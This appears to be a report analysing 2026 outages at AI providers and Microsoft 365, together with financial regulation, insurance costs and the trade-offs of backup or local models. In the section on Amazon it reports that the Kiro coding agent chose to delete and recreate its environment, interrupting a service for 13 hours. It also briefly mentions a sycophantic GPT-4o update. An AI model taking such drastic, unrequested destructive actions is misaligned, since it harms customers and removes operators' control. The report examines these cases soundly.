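Anthropic posted its first notice of errors at 6:26 am Pacific time, according to a copy of its status log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that Grok failed at about 6:30 am. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, followed more than an hour later. The table also draws on the company statements in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

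| | Grok | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble began | 6:30 am | 6:26 am | 7:43 am |
| Trouble ended | about 10:07 am | 9:16 am | 8:17 am (routing error), 9:55 am (all errors) |
| Affected | Apps, website, API and Grok on X | Several models, on the website, the API and coding tools | Many parts of both products, for some users |
| Company's explanation | Outage at a Memphis computing centre | Infrastructure issue | Routing error |

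The choice between OpenAI's two end times affects how unusual the morning looks. The 78-minute overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's outages runs from 7:58 am, when OpenAI opened an incident on its status page, to Claude's recovery. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows that incident closing at 9:55 am. Xinhua treats the later errors as a separate period, after OpenAI had fixed the routing error. The routing error alone overlapped with Claude's trouble for only 34 minutes, close to the 31 minutes expected by chance in 90 days if all the reported downtime came from partial outages.

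A shared data centre is the most likely reason Grok and Claude failed within minutes of each other. Anthropic rents capacity in Memphis from SpaceXAI, which apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Claude's users were told the service was overloaded, according to an automatically written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A sudden loss of machines could explain these messages, but they also appear when demand rises.

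Claude's recovery is also consistent with this explanation. By 8:25 am only two models still had raised error rates, and all were working by 9:16 am, about 50 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved work to capacity it has elsewhere, or it may have fixed an unrelated fault. It told the public only that the cause was an infrastructure issue, and it declined to comment to WIRED. SpaceXAI did not explain what had gone wrong in Memphis.

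Dir.bg's *Защо ChatGPT, Claude и Grok спряха едновременно на 3 септември* points out that a failure in Memphis would not explain ChatGPT's trouble. People also suspected the network company Cloudflare, but it denied any significant disruption, and Microsoft's cloud showed no sign of a serious fault. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, and some Gemini users reported errors. But the only problem Google confirmed was with newly created API keys, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. That looks more like a fault in an account system than a loss of computing power.

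It seems unlikely that users leaving Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI fixed the routing error at 8:17 am, when Claude and Grok were both still in trouble and their users still had a reason to switch, and fixing a route does not reduce demand. The delay of more than an hour would fit an overload, though, since the load on a rival grows as more people give up waiting.

There is also no sign that agents switched automatically in large numbers. Agent software would normally reach OpenAI through its API, so the API should have been among the first services to suffer if automatic switching had caused the overload. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI listed 15 affected parts of ChatGPT, including sign-in and search, and four parts of Codex, but not the API. People switching by hand might still have contributed to the later errors, which continued until after Claude recovered.

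Coincidence is a plausible explanation for the ChatGPT outage, because OpenAI's services fail often. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted four incidents in four days in July. In Wu's registry, Anthropic's longer disruptions cover about 5 per cent of all hours, so an unrelated ChatGPT outage has roughly a one in 20 chance of starting during one of them. The chance is somewhat higher on a weekday morning, when failures are more common. This was also ChatGPT's largest outage in more than a year by number of Downdetector reports, which makes the timing more striking but doesn't rule out coincidence.

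The evidence suggests that one shared fault stopped Grok and part of Claude, and that a separate error caused OpenAI's outage. Early reports did not confirm a common cause for any two of the three outages. OpenAI has since published a write-up of its incident, but confirming the link between the Claude and Grok outages depends on what Anthropic and SpaceXAI disclose.

Whatever caused the outages that morning, a hospital that used Claude with Grok as a backup could have lost both for more than two and a half hours. OpenAI's API would have been a better backup, since OpenAI's incident apparently didn't affect it. The coding tool Cursor, which offers a choice of models, reported problems because Grok and Claude were failing.

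### Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026

Microsoft's outage began in the gateway, a layer of servers between users and many Microsoft 365 services. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces the explanation by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president. In July, Microsoft had started to install a fix on the gateway servers. A defect in the fix made parts of a program wait for one another when a server was busy, until the server stopped responding.

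The new code ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used a different mix of traffic and mostly weaker machines, while the problem was worse on newer servers with more processor cores. Three things then combined to expose it:

- About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems moved Teams, its chat and meeting service, from a separate gateway to the one that also carried email. Such moves are a normal safety measure.
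- Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before.
- American traffic reached its daily peak.

Microsoft said that it had enough spare capacity to cope if the missing servers had been the only problem. Losing 14 per cent of them raises the load on each remaining server by only 16 per cent. But once busy servers began to fail, Microsoft's systems redirected their traffic to the others, making those more likely to fail too. Each remaining server has twice its normal load when half the servers are gone, and five times its normal load when 80 per cent are gone.

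More than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Lamanna's statement gives this figure for the gateway's servers generally, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies it to North America. Partitions between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them, and the outage became global.

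The timeline below uses UTC and combines El Cronista's account with the start and end times in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams moves to the gateway that carries email |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Users begin to lose access to their mailboxes |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Engineers conclude that servers are missing and that a surge in traffic isn't the cause |
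| 13 November, 07:20 | They have reversed the July change on part of the capacity |
| 13 November, 16:10 | Active disruption ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned, and they stopped responding again. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing recent changes were little help because this change was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and put it back. They did this to large groups of servers at once, sometimes more than half of a region. The large groups probably helped because a few returning servers would have had to handle all the waiting traffic alone, the same kind of overload that had made the cascade so fast.

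This was another metastable failure. Microsoft hasn't published figures that separate agents' requests from other waiting traffic. But ordinary email programs reconnect automatically, so they could have sustained the failure without any agents.

The ability to switch between gateways, which had added load before the failure, also kept part of Microsoft 365 running during it. Teams, OneDrive and several other services moved away from the failing gateway, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online, the email service, couldn't move.

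Mail systems hold a message that they can't deliver and try again later, which helped to save the email in this outage. Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and, according to El Cronista, found no permanently lost business messages. The extension mattered because the disruption lasted only ten minutes less than the original limit and left a backlog to deliver.

Microsoft plans to divide the gateway into smaller zones, change how Teams responds to failures and redistribute traffic in a way that can't cause such a cascade, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Like Amazon, Microsoft had to limit its safeguards.

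### How courts, hospitals and cities coped

Organisations did better if they had a way to communicate that didn't depend on Microsoft's email. WOKV's *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reported that the United Kingdom's Supreme Court stopped receiving emails, but people could still use its online portal and contact forms. Baltimore's email was delayed but its city services ran normally, while Austin's city employees could neither send nor receive email. Landes's *Microsoft Outlook Went Down Across 74 Countries* (2026) reported that Air India redirected its email to keep answering customers, and that its flights were unaffected.

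Other organisations found that a service they thought was separate also relied on Microsoft. Some British police forces lost online crime reporting along with email, so they told the public to telephone. A criminal trial in Manchester stopped after delays. In Japan, the government switched to secure telephones, and some companies apparently returned to fax machines.

The outage affected some health services more than others. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, declared an infrastructure emergency but said the outage didn't affect patient care. In Britain, hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The pharmacies' trade association warned that some prescriptions could arrive late because they depended on NHS email.

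An email outage can leave a supplier's staff not knowing what to make, even when the factory is working. Landes reports that a Hong Kong aluminium company could not receive updates from its American customers through Outlook and might have had to delay production if the outage had continued.

Estimates of the damage are rough. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, put losses at about $7 billion, or less than $16 for each of Microsoft 365's more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions. That is plausible for a day of delayed email, but the number of subscriptions doesn't show how many people lost access. Many messages were only delayed, and people could do some of the postponed work the following week.

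### Was AI to blame?

Several other large failures occurred within a few days of Microsoft's. A router fault at an aviation centre in Arkansas led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). United Airlines pilots lost access to several applications for 30 minutes, and an internal network at the National Security Agency also failed. Some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble with their banking.

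People who blamed AI had several explanations in mind. Hackers might have used AI, an agent might have made a destructive change, AI might have written faulty code, or companies might have been rushing to patch weaknesses that AI had found. Evidence against one of these explanations doesn't rule out the others.

Cyberattacks are the least likely explanation. American officials examined the failures and ruled out attacks, and the affected companies gave technical causes. Microsoft said its outage was not related to AI or agents, and El Cronista reports that the company's later account also ruled out "the use of AI tools". Microsoft sells such tools and so has an interest in ruling them out, but its detailed explanation accounts for the cascade without them.

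Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing to the outages. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, asked three experts about such suspicions. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, a software company, said the outages were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code. She compared them to a broken traffic light, which fills one junction with cars and then the streets around it.

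The comparison fits Microsoft's outage very well. It fits the aviation failure fairly well, since officials said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. But how a fault spread doesn't show who wrote the faulty code. Microsoft's cascade would have followed the same course whether or not AI wrote the July fix. Fong-Jones's account is therefore better supported on the mechanism than on the origin of every bug, especially at Chase, which disclosed little more than an internal software bug.

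To find out whether AI-written code causes more outages, companies would need to compare the failure rate of changes written with AI to that of other changes of similar size and risk. If AI helps write most new code, it will have helped write many of the changes that cause outages, even if it makes code safer.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, suggested that AI played an indirect role. He said companies were patching weaknesses on a much larger scale than before, which gives them more chances to break something. The general argument is sound, since AI models have found thousands of weaknesses in recent months, but it doesn't fit Microsoft's case particularly well. The defect arrived in a fix, but Microsoft introduced that fix over several weeks and ran it for more than three months before it caused trouble. No published explanation shows that Microsoft rushed the fix out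 because AI had found a weakness.

David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, blamed pressure to make complex systems faster and cheaper while cutting tests and safeguards. This is compatible with Fong-Jones's view, since failures are more likely to cascade in a system with fewer checks. Microsoft's outage partly supports Woods's explanation. Microsoft had tested the change, but not on enough of the powerful machines that were most vulnerable. This shows that the tests were weak, but doesn't prove that anyone had cut them.

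Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, warned that people see patterns in coincidences. Downdetector data that Walker obtained shows why the week felt unusual: Americans sent nearly 6 million problem reports in seven days, the highest weekly total in a year. But the data also supports Schneier's caution, because only three major outages had occurred in 30 days, compared with a typical five. Greater concentration would be expected to cause fewer but larger failures, though a single month is far too short to establish a trend.

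### An AI agent and a 13-hour interruption at Amazon

A much smaller failure at Amazon is a better example of an agent's involvement. In December 2025, one service, Cost Explorer, was interrupted for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. It shows customers what they are spending on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

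Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with manual changes. The interruption did not affect the company's computing, storage or database services. Amazon also said it had since added safeguards, including a requirement that a second person review access to live systems.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since a harmful deletion requires both permission to delete and someone or something that uses it. They differ over which to blame. Neither account establishes whether an engineer with the same permissions would have taken the same drastic step, which is the important question. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to stress the permissions, but correcting them is also the more dependable remedy because it works whatever the agent decides.

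The case is mildly reassuring about shared dependence, because the damage stayed within one service in one region and customers' own applications could keep running without a spending report. A similar decision could do far more harm if an agent had the same freedom in the system that manages DynamoDB's addresses.

### Failures that stay small

Published outage reports are a biased sample because they mostly cover failures that were not contained. AWS promises a public report only when a failure has a broad and significant effect on customers, such as the loss of a large share of a service's infrastructure. The Cost Explorer interruption was too narrow to qualify, and a newspaper revealed the agent's part in it.

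A useful safeguard can look dangerous if only its failures are reported publicly. Fong-Jones told Walker that no one notices when things go right. Suppose a company redirects traffic away from faulty servers 1,000 times a year and causes a cascade once. If only the cascade gets a public report, redirecting traffic will appear to have made matters worse in every known case. Lamanna wrote that Microsoft's systems redirect traffic often and that this normally prevents interruptions.

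On 19 July 2026, maintenance on cloud infrastructure reduced the capacity of an internal OpenAI identity service in one region. OpenAI (2026) reports that some ChatGPT conversations wouldn't load and some Codex requests failed. Engineers contained the failure by redirecting traffic away from the region, although the same measure helped to spread Microsoft's failure. Everything was working again in just under an hour.

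Four days later, network maintenance went wrong at one of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers and disrupted traffic in and out of a region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours. Then, as OpenAI (2026) explains, the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption, which lasted another three hours. Both incidents started with maintenance in a single region, but this one lasted almost seven times as long.

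## What regulators, insurers and engineers conclude and propose

A bank that used ChatGPT couldn't control the network maintenance that disrupted OpenAI on 23 July 2026, or know how many other banks depended on the same supplier. Regulators can demand that information from suppliers they oversee. Britain and the European Union now supervise some large technology companies directly because banks rely on them, but so far none of these companies mainly sells AI models.

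### How worried is the Bank of England?

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, named reliance on a few suppliers of models and computing as one way AI could create systemic risk, as Shelby recounts. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) added that rapid advances in AI had increased risks to cyber security and operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep its services going when something fails. Two weeks after Microsoft's November outage, the Bank said that recent failures at Microsoft and at Google's cloud showed that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

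That warning was a small part of a report mostly about inflation, share prices and the debts of AI companies. Similarly, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk, then turns to the valuation of AI companies. Central banks take the danger seriously, but they seem to worry more about AI companies' finances than about their outages.

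The Bank of England also convenes an AI Consortium of outside experts. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of how suppliers change their models at short notice, which could cause trouble at many firms at once. Members also noted that speed, autonomy and shared dependencies could produce correlated failures even where firms use different models. Some suggested setting up circuit breakers in advance for the riskiest uses. These are informed opinions, and the minutes include no measurements to support them.

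The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published better evidence in a survey in October 2026. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, but most of the detailed findings come from 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to advise staff who then made the decision. Only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades or starting payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). So for now, the failure of a model provider would mostly leave British bank staff without advice, and payments would usually still go through.

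In the survey, three companies accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported with cloud and computing providers, and three accounted for 54 per cent of those with model providers. Ramp's American data shows much higher concentration among model providers, but the two are hard to compare because the British survey counts a relationship once whether a firm sends the provider ten requests a day or ten million. Firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

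### Supervising the suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and most of its duties fall on financial firms. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems, plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function, and report major incidents. A firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of the incident.

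DORA also lets three EU financial authorities designate certain suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They named 19 in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that, besides the big clouds, the list includes IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. One authority takes the lead for each supplier and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. The supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why, and the authority can publicise the refusal if it finds the explanation inadequate. DORA allows daily fines of up to 1 per cent of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for obstructing the overseer, but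 not for rejecting its recommendations.

Britain's critical third parties regime is similar. The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA supervise them jointly. The first four came under supervision on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares the regime's six fundamental rules to the broad principles that banks already follow. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, more specific duties include testing against hypothetical disasters, reporting incidents in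 stages and assessing their own compliance, and the regulators can order an outside expert's review.

In November the Treasury added five companies that supply investment, data and payment services, as The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports. The government expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no limit.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19, as of July 2026 | 9, as of November 2026 |
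| Large clouds | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Other examples | IBM, Bloomberg, Orange | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
| Companies that mainly sell AI models | None | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore outside direct supervision. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but the British regime covers only the services that regulators consider systemic for finance, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The FCA calls the first four companies cloud and technology providers in its announcement, which doesn't mention AI. The Treasury has so far met only the cloud part of a request from a committee of MPs, which had asked it to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech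 firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

Banks' own duties do extend to AI models. A British bank must decide how much disruption to each important service it could tolerate, then show that it can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. If a payment service relies on Claude, the bank has to plan for losing Claude, even though no financial regulator supervises Anthropic. Reed and colleagues see a weakness in such arrangements, because the bank answers for risks that the developer and other firms in the supply chain have built into the system, and commercial secrecy may stop those firms from telling the bank about them. They propose regulating the supply chain as well, which goes further than either regime does for AI models today.

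It is too early to know whether direct supervision prevents outages. Microsoft's global failure came almost a year after its European designation but only four months after its British one, which is little time to redesign anything. Email may also not be among the services the British regulators oversee. The strongest sanction under both regimes, meant as a last resort, is to stop financial firms from using a supplier. For a large cloud provider, this would cause much the same disruption as an outage.

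The main benefit so far is probably information. Regulators can ask Amazon which of its services depend on Northern Virginia, ask every bank what it runs there, and combine the answers. In January 2026 the British and EU authorities agreed to coordinate their oversight, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Those reports could show how often agents make an outage worse, which nobody has yet counted. Hospitals gain only indirectly, because both regimes exist to protect finance.

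### Does regulation miss AI?

Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that the rules for AI and the rules for keeping services running have developed separately. AI rules, such as the EU's AI Act, cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. Continuity rules cover whether a bank's customers can still make payments when a component fails. A bank could therefore have an accurate, fair and well-documented model but no way to operate without it. Different departments usually handle the two sets of rules, so a model can pass its ethics review without anyone recording which service would stop if it failed.

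Shelby is right that trustworthiness and resilience are different properties, but "gap" overstates the legal problem. As the paper explains, DORA and the British resilience rules already cover AI as they cover any other technology. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this, although those duties don't start until December 2027. The problem is mostly that firms are neglecting duties they already have.

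Shelby offers little evidence of how common that neglect is, but the regulators' later findings support the claim. In their survey, 81 per cent of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important bought-in AI systems. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises examples that the FCA published in October 2026. Some firms had built products around one model with no alternative, and one had to redesign its product when the model's developer retired it. Firms had also rarely tested their plans for leaving cloud providers, so much of the problem may be an old weakness in how they manage suppliers rather than one specific to AI.

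Shelby proposes that a firm sort every AI dependency by how much it matters and how easily the firm could do without it. A dependency is "substitutable" if another model could take over, "degradable" if the service could fall back on staff or a simpler program, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. Dependencies that are both important and irreducible get the most attention.

Under this scheme, the hospital's purchasing agent is degradable while the hospital employs experienced buyers. If the hospital lets them go, the agent becomes irreducible and the risk grows, even though the model and cloud stay the same. Shelby adds that a fallback counts only if the staff exist, still know how to do the work and practise it often enough.

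The scheme has not been tested on real cases, since Shelby's three examples are invented. It also assesses each firm separately. A hundred banks could name the same provider as their substitute, and each would correctly record its dependency as substitutable. Only a regulator that saw all hundred records would notice that the provider couldn't serve every bank at once. Shelby acknowledges this limit and leaves it unsolved.

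### What insurers expect a long outage to cost

The best-known estimate of losses from a long cloud outage is in *Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the risk modelling firm AIR Worldwide. In their scenario, one of the three largest cloud providers goes offline in the United States for three to six days. Their central estimates are total losses of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, or about a fifth.

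Estimates for real events also suggest that insurers would bear only part of the cost. After Amazon's outage in October 2025, the analytics company CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, from the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world.

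| Event | Duration | Total loss, $ billion | Insured loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud offline in the US (Lloyd's and AIR scenario) | 3 to 6 days | 6.9 to 14.7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Amazon, October 2025 (CyberCube) | about 15 hours | not given | 0.04 to 0.58 |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024, Fortune 500 only (Parametrix) | hours to days | 5.4 | 0.54 to 1.08 |

None of these estimates counts agents separately. *Cloud Down* predates agents, and firms have moved a lot of work to the cloud since 2018, so the same outage would probably cost more today. A scenario with agents would also need to include the costs of duplicate orders, of checking unfinished orders, and of work that no remaining employee knows how to do. The rough estimate of about $7 billion for Microsoft's day-long failure is already within the range that Lloyd's and AIR gave for an outage several times as long.

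Insured losses depend heavily on how long an outage lasts, because policies that cover interruptions usually have a waiting period, often around eight to twelve hours. A policy that pays only for time lost after the first ten hours would cover about four and a half hours of an outage as long as Amazon's, but almost 14 hours of one as long as Microsoft's. The insured time would be about three times as long, although Microsoft's outage lasted only about 1.6 times as long as Amazon's.

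Insurers therefore have a strong reason to care whether agents prolong outages. If retries stretched an eight-hour failure to 16 hours, the time lost would double, but the insured time would rise from zero to six hours for every customer with such a policy. An insurer that based its prices on outages from before agents could underestimate its accumulation risk, the industry's term for many policies suffering losses from one event. Insurers thus have reason to ask customers how their agents retry, as well as which cloud they use.

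### Paying for a second provider

Regulators generally favour having an alternative provider. The FCA's examples of good practice include a firm that designed its AI service not to depend on a single supplier. In a September 2026 article on using AI for cyber defence, the Bank of England discussed software layers that coordinate several tools and make it easier to replace a model, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. In the earlier calculation, a backup provider prevented almost eight hours of downtime a year, even when a tenth of failures hit both providers.

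Form3, a payments company and now one of Britain's critical third parties, runs its service on several clouds at once. Its chief legal officer said in a statement reported by The Paypers that the design is meant to keep payments moving when one cloud has trouble. Because every cloud is always doing real work, Form3 learns quickly if one of them can't, whereas a fault in an idle backup can go unnoticed until an emergency.

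This arrangement needs spare capacity. If a company uses n clouds and wants to survive the loss of any one, the others must be able to carry all the work, so the company needs n / (n − 1) times its normal capacity. With two clouds it pays for twice what it normally uses, and with three for one and a half times. It usually also spends more on engineers and software, because each cloud has its own databases, sign-in system and network rules. The company must either build everything separately for each cloud or use only the features that all its clouds share.

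Some engineers and analysts think that preparing a service to switch to a second cloud provider when the first fails is usually not worth it. Lydia Leong, then a cloud analyst at Gartner, argued in *Multicloud failover is almost always a terrible idea* (2021) that regulators were mistaken to encourage it. Keeping two clouds in sync takes constant work and testing, and the added complexity can itself cause outages. Large clouds rarely fail everywhere at once, so spreading a service over several regions of one cloud usually gives better protection for the money. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their Amazon bills, made a similar case in *Multi-Cloud is the Worst Practice*.

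Recent events have weakened part of this argument, since Microsoft's gateway failure crossed regions and Amazon's outage affected sign-in well beyond Northern Virginia. But the point about complexity still holds, and a hospital with two overworked engineers may well be safer with one cloud they understand.

Keeping copies of important data with a second provider costs less than being able to run everything there. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted the cloud systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than half a million members. Members lost access to their accounts for about a week, but the fund recovered, partly because it had backups with another company. A hospital could likewise keep its list of open orders somewhere that neither its cloud provider nor its model provider controls.

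Leong's argument applies much less to AI models than to clouds. Model providers usually charge per token, so a second account costs almost nothing until someone uses it. Agent software that keeps its own record of a task can also continue the task with another provider, whereas moving a database is much harder.

An agent built for one model may not work with another, because developers adjust its instructions to suit a particular model. Another model may read them differently or format its answers in a way the software can't handle. This can happen even between versions of the same model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the newer version had begun to wrap its code in extra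 formatting marks. Current models follow formatting instructions far better, but agent software that receives an unexpected format can still fail.

A firm has to test its agent's tasks on the second model, and repeat the tests when either model changes. It also has to check safety, because the hospital can't assume that a second model will stay within the permitted order amount just because the first always does. The fixed limits in the surrounding software should therefore apply to both. One practical method is to send a few per cent of ordinary work to the second provider all year, so that the hospital can find faults, such as misread delivery dates, before it has to rely on the backup.

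The backup can be useful even if it is less accurate than the main model. Suppose the hospital places ten orders an hour, and the main model gets 1 per cent of them wrong and the backup 5 per cent. During 8.8 hours of downtime a year, the backup would place 88 orders and make three or four more mistakes than the main model would have. Without a backup, all 88 orders would wait for staff.

### Running a model in the building

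A hospital could also run an open-weight model on its own machine. An outage at Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider could not then stop the model, and its developer could not retire it. The agent would still need the hospital's network, its sign-in service and the supplier's ordering system, so a fault in any of these could disrupt its work.

Models that fit on a small machine are weaker than the best cloud models, though the gap may be tolerable. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. Ordering fluid doesn't need the latest abilities, but with the same error rates as before, using the weaker model all year would cause about 3,500 extra mistakes in 87,600 orders. For many organisations, a local model therefore makes more sense as a backup than as the main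 model. It is also less likely than a second cloud model to fail at the same time as the main one.

Upkeep is a bigger worry, because a cloud company has specialists on duty all night, while a hospital's server may depend on one engineer who could be away. On 19 July 2022, when temperatures in London reached 40°C, both data centres of the Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust failed, and the trust needed weeks to restore its systems fully. Google and Oracle also had cooling failures in London that day, but they restored service within about two days. The comparison is useful because all three faced the same heat, but one day isn't enough to show which kind of data centre is more reliable in general.

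Broader comparisons are scarce, partly because organisations seldom publish the uptime of their own servers. Google reported that Gmail was down for about seven minutes a month on average in 2010. Using figures from the Radicati Group, a market research firm, it calculated that Gmail was 32 times as reliable as the average email system, implying almost four hours of downtime a month for the average system. Google was advertising its own product, and the data is old. But even if the true ratio was only a quarter as large, organisations would have lost much less time by moving their email to the cloud. The evidence therefore suggests that large providers have less total downtime, but it gives little indication of how severe an outage would be in its worst hour.

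Local machines fail at more varied times and for more varied reasons, which makes them attractive to society as a whole. When one hospital's server overheats, its neighbours can lend it supplies. That variety disappears if all the machines run the same software. The CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them belonged to organisations that shared no cloud. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. If thousands of hospitals installed the same open model from the same software package, a bad update could stop their agents at the same time, and no central team could restart them.

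### The safety case for a few large providers

Having few providers also makes AI easier to control, because a government can inspect a dozen cloud companies much more easily than a million scattered servers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI through the companies that supply computing power. These companies could protect AI systems from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, check what customers claim about their work, and withdraw service from those who break the rules. The proposal works because the most advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, which few companies can supply.

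Heim and colleagues focused mainly on the development of very powerful models, and a cloud company may see little of what a small purchasing agent does. The model provider sees more, because the agent sends it a request at every step. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state were using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. It investigated for ten days and banned the accounts as it found them. If the hackers had run an open model on their own computers, no provider could have watched them or cut them off.

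The same position lets a provider stop agents that are merely faulty. If an update makes a model confirm orders it should question, the provider can withdraw the update for every customer. OpenAI took about a day to roll back its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If a million owners ran separate copies, each would have to decide to fix their own, and some would never hear of the problem.

A hospital that runs its own email servers doesn't depend on a cloud provider, but this can put it at greater risk. In March 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email software for organisations that run their own servers. Microsoft's cloud email did not have these flaws. Ten days after Microsoft published the fixes, about 82,000 servers still lacked them, by the company's count.

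These are strong reasons to hesitate before spreading billions of agents across private machines. An outage lasts hours, while harmful agents that nobody can switch off could do damage for much longer. If agents become far more capable, the ability to stop them may matter more than a few extra hours of service each year.

Centralisation also gives attackers a more valuable target. In 2023 hackers used a single Microsoft signing key to read cloud mailboxes at about 22 organisations, including American government departments. A system that sends fixes to every customer can also spread faults to all of them. Google reported that in June 2025 a policy change with blank fields spread through its cloud's regions within seconds and crashed the system that checks customers' requests. Providers can reduce this risk by releasing changes in stages, but when the change is an urgent security fix, the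 last customers to receive it stay exposed for longer.

Providers can also cut off customers' access to services that are working properly. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. The following month Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

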